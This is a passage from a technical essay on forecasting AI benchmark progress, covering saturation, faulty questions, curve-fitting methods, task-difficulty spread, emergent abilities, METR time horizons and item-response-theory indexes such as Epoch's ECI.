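However, AI models with scores near 100% still fail some tasks that aren't faulty. Vendrow and colleagues cleaned up samples of 15 older benchmarks. On most of the originals, faulty questions explained more than half of the AI models' failures. But on most of the cleaned versions, no AI model scored 100%.

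Hard benchmarks may have more errors partly because of how people build them. Suppose 5% of draft questions are faulty and AI models can solve 80% of the sound ones. If the creators keep only questions that the models fail, they keep all the faulty questions and a fifth of the sound ones, so the faulty share rises to 21%. Errors are common in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions meant to be hard for AI. *HLE-Verified* (2026) confirmed 668 questions as correct and repaired another 1,143. Eight leading AI models scored 7–10 points higher on average on the revised version, and 30–40 points higher on questions whose original wording or answer was wrong.

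### How saturation changes the set of benchmarks

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. These levels of saturation occurred in 42.9% of benchmarks under two years old and 54.5% of those over five years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age and the number of tasks were the most consistent predictors of saturation in a joint analysis. Keeping test questions private made no clear difference, but only four benchmarks did so.

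The figure of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation. Their index is exp(−(Δ/SE)²), where Δ is the gap between the scores of the first- and fifth-ranked AI models and SE is the standard error of that gap. They calculate SE with the square root of the number of tasks, instead of the number itself, to keep very large benchmarks from dominating. If the top five AI models on a 500-task benchmark range from 93% to 95%, the index is 0.92, which counts as very high saturation. With the actual number of tasks, it would be 0.17, which counts as low. Switching to the actual number left only 18.3% of the benchmarks in the same category, though their ranking was similar. The index can also be high when the top AI models cluster at a low score, so AI models may still have plenty of room to improve on some of the 29 benchmarks.

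Other evidence suggests that saturation is getting faster. Epoch AI's estimate of one to three years now looks long. Its *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* argues that most benchmarks saturate within months and very good ones last a year or two. Stanford HAI reports that leading AI models gained 30 points on Humanity's Last Exam in a single year.

Saturated benchmarks often stop getting new scores. Vals AI no longer runs new AI models on *GPQA Diamond*, a set of graduate-level science questions on which its top listed scores are 94.7% to 95.5%. New benchmarks start near 0%. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises creators to aim for an initial score of 0.1% to 10% for leading AI models.

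This turnover can reverse the trend in an average. Suppose the best scores on three benchmarks are 92%, 60% and 25%, for an average of 59%. A year later they are 96%, 80% and 50%, for an average of 75%. If researchers replace the first benchmark with a new one on which the best score is 5%, the later average is 45%, which is 14 points lower than the year before even though scores rose on all three original benchmarks.

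Turnover also removes benchmarks just as their curves flatten. A forecaster who looks only at benchmarks in current use will see too little of the slowdown near the ceiling, and a straight line may seem to fit better than it should. Using the same benchmarks throughout avoids the artificial fall in the average, but only if someone keeps testing new AI models on them.

### Better ways to fit and report the scores

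Most simple curve fits use least squares, which minimises the squared distances between the curve and the data. Least squares on logits gives a score of 95% the same weight as a score of 50%, although on 40 tasks the 95% should get only about a fifth as much. Fitting the percentages directly gives scores near 0% and 100% too little weight.

A forecaster can avoid both problems by fitting the curve to the number of tasks solved. If an AI model solves k of n tasks and the curve predicts a success rate of p, the logarithm of the probability of that result is, apart from a constant:

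k·log(p) + (n−k)·log(1−p)

This is the binomial log-likelihood, and the best curve has the highest total across all AI models. A perfect score needs no correction here. For a score of 40 out of 40, raising the predicted success rate from 80% to 95% improves the log-likelihood by 6.9, but raising the rate from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.4. The perfect score therefore raises the fitted curve without tying it to any particular value close to 100%.

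For example, suppose three AI models released one year apart solve 20, 30 and then 40 of 40 tasks. The table shows the results of fitting a logistic curve in four ways.

| Method | Logits gained per year | Years from the first model to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares on logits, perfect score left out | 1.10 | 4.2 |
| Least squares on logits, half a task added | 2.20 | 2.3 |
| Least squares on logits, a whole task added | 1.86 | 2.6 |
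| Binomial likelihood | 1.70 | 2.8 |

Leaving out the perfect score is the worst choice, because it discards the best AI model's result. The resulting curve predicts 90% at year 2, and an AI model with that success rate would solve all 40 tasks only about 1.5% of the time.

The binomial likelihood can understate uncertainty on large benchmarks, because AI models released at the same time differ in ability as well as luck. A beta-binomial likelihood allows each AI model's true success rate to vary around the curve. If that variation has a standard deviation of five percentage points where the curve is at 50%, 500 tasks provide only as much information about the trend as about 83 would without the variation. Bowyer and colleagues use the same kind of distribution for a related problem, where questions come in groups, such as several about one passage of text.

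Neither likelihood corrects for guessing or faulty tasks. To correct for them, the forecaster can replace σ(a+bt) with g + (c−g)σ(a+bt), setting the floor g from the number of answer choices and the ceiling c from an audit. An audited ceiling is usually better than one fitted to early scores, but given the disagreement over SWE-bench Verified, it is sensible to repeat the forecast with several plausible ceilings.

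When an AI model scores 100%, the forecaster can report a lower bound on its true success rate. After 40 successes in 40 tasks, the true rate is at least 92.8%, or 2.6 logits, with 95% confidence. After 500 in 500, the bound is 99.4%, or 5.1 logits. Neither bound limits how high the model's ability could be, whereas the half-count correction produces a single estimate of it.

The lack of an upper bound matters for safety. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) argues that people could once cite particular benchmark scores as evidence of what AI models could not do, but that this had become much harder by early 2026. Lee describes the same difficulty at METR, which estimates the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR's estimate for it ranged from 5 to 66 hours.

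## How do the mix of easy and hard tasks and the scoring rule shape a trend?

The curves so far assume that all tasks in a benchmark are equally hard, but most benchmarks mix tasks that AI models solved long ago with tasks that none can solve yet. The trend in the score therefore reflects the spread of difficulty as well as the pace of progress. It also depends on how much of a task a model must get right to earn credit.

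### The score as an average of many curves

Let θ stand for an AI model's ability and d for a task's difficulty, both in logits. A common simplification is that the model solves the task with probability σ(θ−d), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty. The benchmark score is then the average of σ(θ−d) over all tasks.

If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, this average is close to another logistic curve, but a flatter one:

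score ≈ σ((θ−m)/√(1+πs²/8))

If task difficulty has a standard deviation of s logits, the slope of the benchmark's score curve is multiplied by 1/√(1+πs²/8), which is 0.85 when s = 1 and 0.62 when s = 2. If ability rises by one logit every six months, the success rate on a single task climbs from 10% to 90% in 2.2 years, but the score on a benchmark with s = 2 takes 3.5 years to do the same. A forecaster who sees only a slow rise in the score cannot tell whether AI models are improving slowly or the tasks vary widely in difficulty.

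The spread of difficulties also affects the shape of the curve. When the spread is wide, the score is roughly the share of tasks whose difficulty is below the AI model's ability. If the difficulties follow a wide bell curve, the trend is close to a probit curve. A long tail of very hard tasks makes the score rise more slowly near the top, as on a Gompertz curve, even if ability keeps rising at the same pace.

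When a model makes repeated attempts at a benchmark, its average failure rate can fall much more slowly than its failure rate on each problem. If an AI model has a 50% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of failing ten times in a row is 0.1%. But if the success rates of different problems are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the average chance of failing ten times is 9%, and after 100 attempts it is still 1%. Almost all the remaining failures come from problems with success rates near zero. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves a general version of this. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average across the benchmark falls more slowly, as a power law, if and only if the distribution of success rates has a power-law shape near zero.

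### Steady progress that looks like a plateau

Difficulties can also fall into clusters. In the next example, half of a benchmark's tasks have difficulty −2 and half +4. The best AI model starts with an ability of −2 and gains one logit a year.

| Year | Easy half | Hard half | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 1 | 73% | 1% | 37% |
| 2 | 88% | 2% | 45% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | 50% |
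| 4 | 98% | 12% | 55% |
| 5 | 99% | 27% | 63% |
| 6 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 7 | 100% | 73% | 87% |
| 8 | 100% | 88% | 94% |

Progress is steady, with every task gaining one logit a year, yet the score seems to stall around 50% and then speed up. Converting the score to logits does not remove the illusion. The yearly gain in the score's logit still falls from 0.56 to 0.20 and then climbs to 0.90.

A forecaster in year 3 has only the first four scores. The next table shows the predictions of three curves fitted to those scores by least squares.

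| Curve | Largest miss on the first four scores | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 8 | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.8 points | 60% | 76% | 93% | Year 7.6 |
| Logistic, ceiling of 100% | 2.3 points | 60% | 75% | 86% | Year 9.1 |
| Logistic, free ceiling | 0.2 points | 52% | 54% | 54% | Never |
| Actual scores | – | 55% | 75% | 94% | Year 7.4 |

The curve that fits the past scores best gives by far the worst forecast. It is a logistic curve whose ceiling is estimated from the data. It follows the rise in scores on the easy tasks almost perfectly, but that rise slows as those tasks run out, so the fit puts the ceiling at 54%, below the next score of 55%.

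The straight line does well here by luck. If the hard tasks had difficulty +6 instead of +4, a line through the first four scores would reach 90% in year 8.3, but the actual score wouldn't reach it until year 9.4.

### Forecasting easy and hard tasks separately

The forecaster would have had a much better chance with separate results for each half of the benchmark. By year 3 the easy half is nearly solved, and the success rate on the hard half has risen from 0.2% to 0.7%, 1.8% and then 4.7%. The odds of success on the hard half have grown by a factor of 2.7 each year, and extending that trend gives the right answer. Such low rates are hard to measure, however. With 100 hard tasks and one attempt at each, the four AI models would solve about zero, one, two and five. Making many attempts at each task would help.

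Xu, Chen and colleagues used this approach in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) to predict a large AI model's scores before training it. They trained smaller models, had each one answer every question 100 times, and grouped questions whose success rates rose in a similar way. They then fitted a separate curve to each group, set aside the groups with no usable trend, and used the rest to estimate the score on the full benchmark. On eight benchmarks, the average error for a 70-billion-parameter model was 1.55%. Outside forecasters can rarely do this, because they would need results for every question from a family of AI models trained in the same way.

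Scores on some groups of questions do not improve steadily. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted the 14,042 questions of MMLU into ten levels of difficulty and compared 56 AI models with different amounts of training compute. As compute grew, results on the hardest questions got worse and then better, while results on the easiest questions improved, got worse and then improved again. At first the two patterns roughly cancelled out, so the total score stayed flat. It rose sharply once both groups were improving.

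One of the hard questions asks where heat "doesn't flow from" and to. Smaller AI models tended to overlook the negation. On average, they gave a probability of 29% to the answer that would be right without it and 18% to the correct one. An AI model that has learned some physics but misses the negation can do worse on this question than one that guesses at random.

Wu and Lo then forecast the rise on three sets of questions by fitting separate curves to the easy and hard groups, using only AI models from before the rise. The forecasts captured the rise better than a single S-curve fitted to the total. However, they used the full data to locate the start of the rise and chose flexible curves to match patterns they had already seen, advantages a real forecaster would not have.

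### When one mistake fails the whole task

Many benchmark tasks have several steps, and an AI model usually gets credit only if the final result is right. If the model succeeds at each of L steps with probability q, and errors are independent, it completes the task with probability q^L. With ten steps, a success rate of 90% per step gives 35% on the whole task, 95% gives 60%, and 99% gives 90%.

All-or-nothing scoring therefore hides early progress and compresses later progress into a shorter period. The table shows an AI model whose ability on single steps rises by one logit a year.

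| Year | Success per step | Success on a ten-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 4% |
| 2 | 88% | 28% |
| 3 | 95% | 62% |
| 4 | 98% | 83% |
| 5 | 99% | 94% |

A benchmark that gave credit for each correct step would produce the scores in the middle column. With all-or-nothing scoring and 100 tasks, the year 0 model would probably score zero, and the model from two years later would score 28%.

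The scoring rule can be a reason to prefer one S-curve over another. When the success rate per step, q, is high, q^L is close to the Gompertz curve exp(−L·e^(−θ)), where θ is ability on a single step. In the example, a logistic curve through the scores for years 0 and 1 predicts 68% for year 2, and a Gompertz curve predicts 24%. The actual score is 28%. A rule that counts a task as solved if any one of several attempts succeeds leads instead towards the complementary log-log curve. Knowing how a benchmark awards credit is useful because scores alone often cannot distinguish these curves, as the comparison of fits in EdgeBench showed.

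The assumption that steps succeed independently is crude. An AI model that corrects its own mistakes will do better on long tasks than q^L implies, and one early misunderstanding can make all the later steps fail. Real benchmarks also mix tasks of different lengths, so the overall score doesn't follow the curve for any single length.

### The debate over sudden jumps

In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported that large language models had "emergent" abilities, which smaller models lacked and nobody could have predicted by extending the smaller models' results. One example was arithmetic, where Finnveden had already found a rise too sharp for a straight line to fit. If such jumps are common, an AI model could acquire a dangerous skill with little warning from earlier scores.

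*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the scoring rule produced most of the sudden jumps in score that researchers had called emergent abilities. On BIG-Bench, over 92% of these abilities appeared under just two rules. One gave credit only for an exact match with the right answer, and the other only if the model gave the correct option the highest probability.

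They tested the idea on arithmetic with the GPT-3 family. When they rescored the same answers by counting the wrong characters, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, they found that the smaller models' accuracy, which had looked like zero, was low but above chance. They also used a harsh scoring rule to create apparent jumps in image-processing systems, where nobody had reported any.

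The argument explains many of the jumps, but not all. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists tasks that still show jumps under a different scoring rule, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation. The survey also criticises the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search for jumps, which divides the total change in a score by the typical change between neighbouring AI models. For scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the statistic is 8.5, too low to count as emergence, although most people would call the rise from 20% to 90% a jump.

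Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 AI models of different sizes and compared their benchmark scores with their loss. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, including MMLU and GSM8K, scores stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. The value of 2.2 applies only to models trained on the same text in the same way. On the two multiple-choice exams among the four, the threshold remained when they measured the probability of the correct answer instead of counting correct answers. Wu and Lo also found that MMLU results rose sharply under a continuous measure, and the opposing groups of questions they identified are one possible explanation for the flat stretch before the rise.

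*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including the average length of the words that the AI models produced, changed abruptly at the same point in training. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares AI models that learned addition from different random starting points. Their results on numbers of unfamiliar length fell into two distinct groups, even under a continuous measure, so whether an AI model acquires such a skill at a given size may depend partly on luck. Both studies show that real jumps can happen, but because they used small models, they don't show how often jumps happen in leading AI models.

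*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that the scoring rule explains some reported jumps but not those seen in continuous measures or in AI models' internal workings. It leaves open which jumps in behaviour come from real changes inside the model.

A smoother measure is worth trying whenever a score is stuck near zero, because it may reveal progress that the score hides. Given what Du and colleagues found, a flat line on the smoother measure is weaker evidence that no improvement is coming. The forecaster also has to convert the prediction back to the original score, since users usually care whether the whole task gets done.

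### Typical tasks and average success

Varied task difficulty causes another problem for forecasts about high reliability. METR summarises an AI model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a stated probability. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Tasks that take people an hour vary in how hard they are for AI, so an "80% time horizon of one hour" could mean that the model has an 80% chance on an hour-long task of typical difficulty, or that it averages 80% over all hour-long tasks.

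These two definitions give the same answer at 50% if difficulties are spread evenly around the middle, but they differ at 80%. If the spread is s = 2, an AI model with an 80% chance on the typical hour-long task averages only about 70% over all hour-long tasks. Its chance falls to 35% on a task two logits harder than typical, but rises only to 97% on one two logits easier. To average 80%, it needs about a 90% chance on the typical task. Below 50% the effect reverses, so a model with a 20% chance on the typical task averages about 30%.

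Jonas Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed METR's results with a statistical model that estimates each task's difficulty separately from its length, and found that tasks of the same length varied widely in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length was as hard for AI models as a task 4.7 times as long, and at two standard deviations the factor was about 23. Moss calculated that 80% horizons based on average success were about a tenth as long as those based on typical tasks. Moss believed that METR's method described typical tasks, and therefore concluded that its published 80% horizons were about ten times too long.

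METR staff disputed this in the comments. One researcher pointed out that METR fits its curve to all attempts at all tasks of each length, both easy and hard, so its result should be closer to the average. Varied difficulty flattens that curve, as it does the curve for a whole benchmark. For one recent AI model, probably Claude Opus 4.5, the researcher compared METR's published figure of 42 minutes with the results of Moss's method, which were about 110 minutes for typical tasks and 5 minutes for the average. Moss conceded that it was wrong to say METR's approach described typical tasks, but doubted that the approach measured average success either.

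Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, agreed that average success is the right definition, but Barry's own statistical model, which used that definition, produced 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading AI models. Barry suspected that errors in the task lengths explained part of the disagreement. Only about five of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who had completed them, and the rest had estimates. If an estimate is wrong, Moss's method counts the error as a difference in difficulty, which widens the spread and shortens the average horizon.

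The spread in difficulty Moss found is also too small to explain the whole gap. If success fell equally fast with difficulty on every task, and difficulties followed a bell curve, a standard deviation equivalent to a 4.7-fold change in task length could make the two kinds of 80% horizon differ by at most a factor of 3.7. Moss's statistical model also lets the rate at which success falls vary from task to task, which may account for some of the rest.

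Later evidence mostly supports METR on this point. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines the horizon by average success and calculates that average explicitly, allowing for varied difficulty. For the strongest AI models, the resulting curves are nearly the same as those from a simple logistic fit. The curves differ more for weaker models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, because METR's tasks of 2 to 30 minutes barely get harder as they get longer.

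Nguyen and Fithian also found that an AI model's repeated attempts at the same task all had the same result in 83% of cases. If task length alone determined the chance of success, the figure would be about 60%. An average success rate of 80% therefore comes largely from a mix of tasks the model always solves and tasks it always fails. Retrying the tasks it always fails will help little.

METR's 80% horizons have problems of their own. According to METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), they began as something of an afterthought, and the fitted curve has too few adjustable numbers to estimate them separately from the 50% horizons. A few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the whole curve. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Barry changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to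 over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Other reasonable curves raised recent AI models' 80% horizons by up to 100%. Barry estimated, with great uncertainty, that errors in the task lengths might make the published 80% horizons about another 20% too low. Both findings suggest that these horizons are too short, whereas Moss had argued that they were too long.

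If the trend is exponential, even a tenfold error in the horizon would shift dates by only about 14 months, at Moss's estimate of one doubling every 4.3 months. In Moss's forecasts with a steady exponential trend, AI models reach an 80% horizon of one month in February 2029 on the typical definition and in October 2030 on the average one.

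## How does item response theory join many benchmarks into one trend?

Most of the forecasts so far extend the scores on a single benchmark, which stays informative for a year or two at most before the best AI models saturate it. Item response theory (IRT) lets forecasters follow progress for longer. Educational testers developed it to compare students who had sat different exams, and forecasters use it to place AI models from different years on one ability scale with no upper limit. They can then extend the trend in ability and calculate the score it implies on a given benchmark.

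### Comparing AI models that took different tests

The simplest version of IRT is the one-parameter or Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each task a difficulty b, both in logits. The probability of success is the formula that the previous section used for a single task:

P = σ(θ − b)

Suppose AI model A took only an old test and model B took only a new one. We can still compare them if a third model, C, took both. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that all tasks within a test are equally hard.

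| AI model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | – |
| C | 88% | 27% |
| B | – | 73% |

We can set the old test's difficulty at 0, so A's score of 50% means an ability of 0. C's 88% has a logit of 2, so C's ability is 2. On the new test, C's 27% has a logit of −1, so that test's difficulty is one logit above C's ability, at 3. B's 73% has a logit of 1, which puts B's ability at 4. B is therefore four logits more able than A, although they took none of the same tests. The formula also predicts the missing scores, which are 98% for B on the old test and 5% for A on the new one.

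The comparison depends on four noisy scores, and their errors add up. With 100 tasks in each test, the four-logit gap has a standard error of about half a logit. Longer chains of tests accumulate more error, and the link between two tests is especially imprecise if the AI models that took both scored close to 0% or 100% on one of them.

The two-parameter model, which Frederic Lord and Allan Birnbaum developed in the 1950s and 1960s, adds a slope a for each task:

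P = σ(a(θ − b))

The slope, also called discrimination, sets how fast success rises with ability. If the new test in our example has a slope of 2, C's score implies a difficulty of 2.5, and B's ability is 3 instead of 4. We can't tell from the three AI models' scores which slope is right, but we could if a fourth model took both tests. If it scored 95% on the old test, its ability would be 3, and it should score 50% on the new test if the slope is 1 and 73% if the slope is 2. In practice, software estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by searching for the values that best reproduce the results.

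Under the Rasch model, two AI models that solve the same number of tasks on the same test get the same ability. A two-parameter model can give them different abilities, because success on a task with a steep slope counts for more. Unlike accuracy, ability also accounts for task difficulty. In *Position*, Jo and Wilson (2026) compared accuracy and ability for seven open AI models. The rankings mostly agreed, but one small Qwen model had the same accuracy on two sets of questions and a lower ability on the easier set.

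### Treating a whole benchmark as one item

IRT normally works with the results on individual questions, which it calls items. For many AI benchmarks only total scores are available, so Ho and colleagues treat each benchmark as a single item in their Rosetta Stone paper:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the AI model's ability (the paper calls it capability), D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope.

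The slope now reflects how much a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. As the previous section showed, a wide spread makes the benchmark's curve flatter than that of any of its tasks. The logistic shape is also a stronger assumption for a benchmark than for one task. If half the tasks are easy and half are very hard, scores level off in the middle of the range, and no choice of α and D can reproduce that plateau.

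Each task's weight also becomes arbitrary, because the fit counts a score on a benchmark of 100 tasks as much as a score on a benchmark of 10,000. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence without adding any information. They accept these drawbacks because total scores let them include many more benchmarks, over a much wider range of difficulty.

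### The Rosetta Stone estimates

Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, some from Epoch AI's own tests and some from other publishers. Every AI model had scores on at least four benchmarks, but the data cover only 19% of the possible pairs of AI model and benchmark.

The fit starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. Software then adjusts them to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty that discourages extreme values. The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or units, because adding 5 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the difficulty of WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, at 0 and its slope at 1. That leaves 253 numbers to estimate,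 with about five scores for each. Choosing a different benchmark as the anchor makes little difference.

| AI model | Release | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 1.81 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 2.28 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.51 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.65 |

Among AI models released since 2023, the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The estimate does not depend heavily on any one benchmark. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, the median trend was 0.54, and 95% of the trends lay between 0.43 and 0.64. They also checked whether developers had tuned their AI models to well-known benchmarks. Estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that developers report than on others, a difference that equals less than three months of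 progress and was not statistically significant.

The starting date matters more. Adding the few AI models from 2019 to 2022 lowers the trend to 0.42 units a year. The interval for this estimate, 0.37 to 0.46, lies almost entirely below the first interval. Ho and colleagues prefer the later start because the older data are sparse and less relevant to the future.

Extending the line of 0.55 units a year gives an ability of about 4.4 by October 2028, which converts to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The forecast assumes that whatever drove past progress will continue at the same pace. That pace could change if growth in training compute slows down or AI systems speed up AI research.

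In the paper's one backtest, extending the frontier's trend from the start of September 2024 slightly underestimates the AI models of the following year. Including AI models from before 2023 makes the underestimate larger. The likely cause is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Every AI model that set a new high after the forecast date was a reasoning model. Ho and colleagues chose that date to make the test hard, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds that progress sped up in 2024.

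A small miss at an unfavourable moment is encouraging, but this is only one forecast over one year. A strict backtest would also need to estimate every ability using only the scores available in September 2024, because later results change the estimates for older AI models and benchmarks.

An appendix replaces the logistic curve with a clipped line, on which the score rises in proportion to ability and stops abruptly at 0% and 100%. The clipped line explains 86.8% of the variation in scores and the logistic curve 86.4%, and both have a typical error of about ten percentage points. They also predict scores left out of the fit about equally well. As with EdgeBench, the data don't show which shape is better, but the two shapes give different forecasts near the top. If they are equally steep at 50%, the line reaches 100% at the ability where the logistic curve is only at 88%. The appendix doesn't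 show whether the trend in ability would be equally straight under both curves.

### From an ability back to a score

To predict when AI models will solve most of a particular benchmark, a forecaster converts their projected ability into a score by putting it into the formula with the benchmark's difficulty and slope. On WinoGrande, which has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, the formula gives a score of 93% for GPT-5 and 99% for an ability of 4.4.

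Epoch AI publishes an updated version of the estimates as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks, according to its *Overview*. The index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Those two models are 0.84 units apart on the paper's scale, so the trend of 0.55 units a year is about 13 ECI points a year.

The index's fitting method has also changed to Bayesian statistics, which produce a range of plausible values for each ability, difficulty and slope. The new method allows scores to scatter less around the prediction near 0% and 100% than in the middle, which partly fixes the weighting problem that least squares has near the ends of the scale. Since the two reference AI models have fixed values, the published 90% intervals describe the uncertainty about how far another AI model is from them.

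Epoch AI illustrates the effect of slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2, has a slope of 0.21. Suppose the best AI model has an ECI of 140 and the frontier rises by 13 points a year.

| Years from now | ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
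| 0 | 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 1 | 153 | 65% | 83% |
| 2 | 166 | 84% | 99% |

AI models do worse on ARC-AGI than on WeirdML at first, but the frontier reaches 90% on ARC-AGI after 1.2 years and on WeirdML after 2.5. A forecaster with only the current scores would have no reason to expect the frontier to reach 90% on ARC-AGI first. If a benchmark has a guessing floor or faulty tasks, the forecaster then has to undo the rescaling described earlier.

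This method uses much more evidence than an S-curve fitted to one benchmark. An AI model that scores 0% on a hard benchmark still contributes to the trend through its scores on easier ones. Older benchmarks on which AI models have already gone from low scores to high ones also provide some support for the shape of the curve.

The formula's predictions are fairly good on average. Ho and colleagues report that it explains 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. They suggest it could help forecast scores on individual benchmarks, especially those that few AI models have taken. When a benchmark depends heavily on skills that a single ability does not capture, they think it may be better to extrapolate from the benchmark's own scores.

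### Benchmarks that every AI model fails

A new benchmark with few results is also where the method is least reliable, because scores near 0% fit many combinations of difficulty and slope. Suppose an AI model with an ability of 2.65, the paper's estimate for GPT-5, scores 2% on a new benchmark. The difficulty must be 3.6 if the slope is 4, or 4.6 if the slope is 2. With frontier ability rising by 0.55 units a year, AI models reach 50% after 1.8 years in the first case and 3.5 years in the second.

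Testing weaker AI models would hardly help. A model with an ability of 2.35 should score 0.6% in the first case and 1.1% in the second, and a benchmark of 100 tasks is too small to distinguish these scores. Ho and colleagues think this probably makes their estimates for the hardest benchmarks somewhat too high, which would make forecasts for those benchmarks too late.

The Bayesian version of the index reduces the problem. It estimates from all the benchmarks together how much slopes usually vary, so a benchmark with little information of its own gets a slope near the typical one and a wide interval. Epoch AI also leaves out any AI model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%. This makes the ability estimates more reliable, but the difficulty of a benchmark with only low scores is still uncertain. A forecaster can repeat the calculation with several slopes from similar benchmarks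 and update it once a few AI models score above about 10%.

### What a single ability leaves out

AI models with the same overall ability can have very different strengths. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists scores for several models with an ECI between 136.2 and 136.5. On OTIS Mock AIME, the set of competition mathematics problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 22% without extended reasoning, GPT-4.1 scored 38%, and a version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 scored 51%. A forecast based on overall ability alone would give all three nearly the same score.

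Models from the same developer share some of these differences. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and that Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude's advantage in software has persisted across most generations, while its gap in mathematics may be closing.

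Sudden progress on one benchmark is a bigger problem for forecasts. The leading scores on ARC-AGI-3 described earlier rose from 0.43% to 62.7% in four months, a gain of 6.0 logits. If ARC-AGI-3 had the same slope as ARC-AGI, that gain would require a rise of 28 ECI points, or about two years of progress at 13 points a year. General ability is unlikely to have risen that much in four months, so the gain probably also reflects skills specific to the benchmark, a steeper slope or a change in set-up. The trend in ability could not have predicted any of these.

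One response is to estimate ability separately for each field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For the first two, Epoch AI keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each AI model's ability from its scores in that field. The cyber index needs a separate fit with 34 extra benchmarks, because the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. These indexes show which AI models are unusually strong in a field, but not whether AI is improving faster in mathematics than in software, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

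Multi-dimensional IRT gives each AI model several abilities at once. With two abilities, the formula is:

P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b)

If one AI model has an ability of 3 in coding and 1 in mathematics, and another has the reverse, they get the same score on a benchmark that weights the two skills equally. On a pure coding benchmark with a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0 and b = 2, the first scores 73% and the second 27%. A forecaster would extend a separate trend for each ability and combine the trends using the benchmark's weights.

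Some evidence supports including a second ability in the model. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of almost the same data, in which two components explained most of the variation in scores. The first was close to the general ability that Ho and colleagues estimate. Burnham called the second "Claudiness" because it combined strength in coding with weakness in vision and mathematics. Ho and colleagues also cite work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto that reduces benchmark scores to a few components, which rise in proportion to the logarithm of training compute within a family of AI models.

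However, estimating more abilities requires more data. If each AI model in the Rosetta Stone data had four abilities, and each benchmark had four slopes and a difficulty, there would be about 900 numbers to estimate instead of 253, from the same 1,324 scores. The scores also do not determine what the abilities are, because replacing "coding" and "mathematics" with their sum and their difference, and changing the slopes to match, would leave every prediction the same.

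The usual remedy is to specify in advance which skills each task needs, but the results then depend on that choice. Jo and Wilson first estimated several AI models' social reasoning by assuming that poor results on a film-recommendation task could only mean poor social reasoning. When they added world knowledge as a possible explanation, the estimates of social reasoning rose markedly. For most forecasts, it seems better to use the available data to estimate one general ability, and allow for how far AI models usually deviate from it, than to estimate four abilities poorly.

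### Are equal steps in ability really equal?

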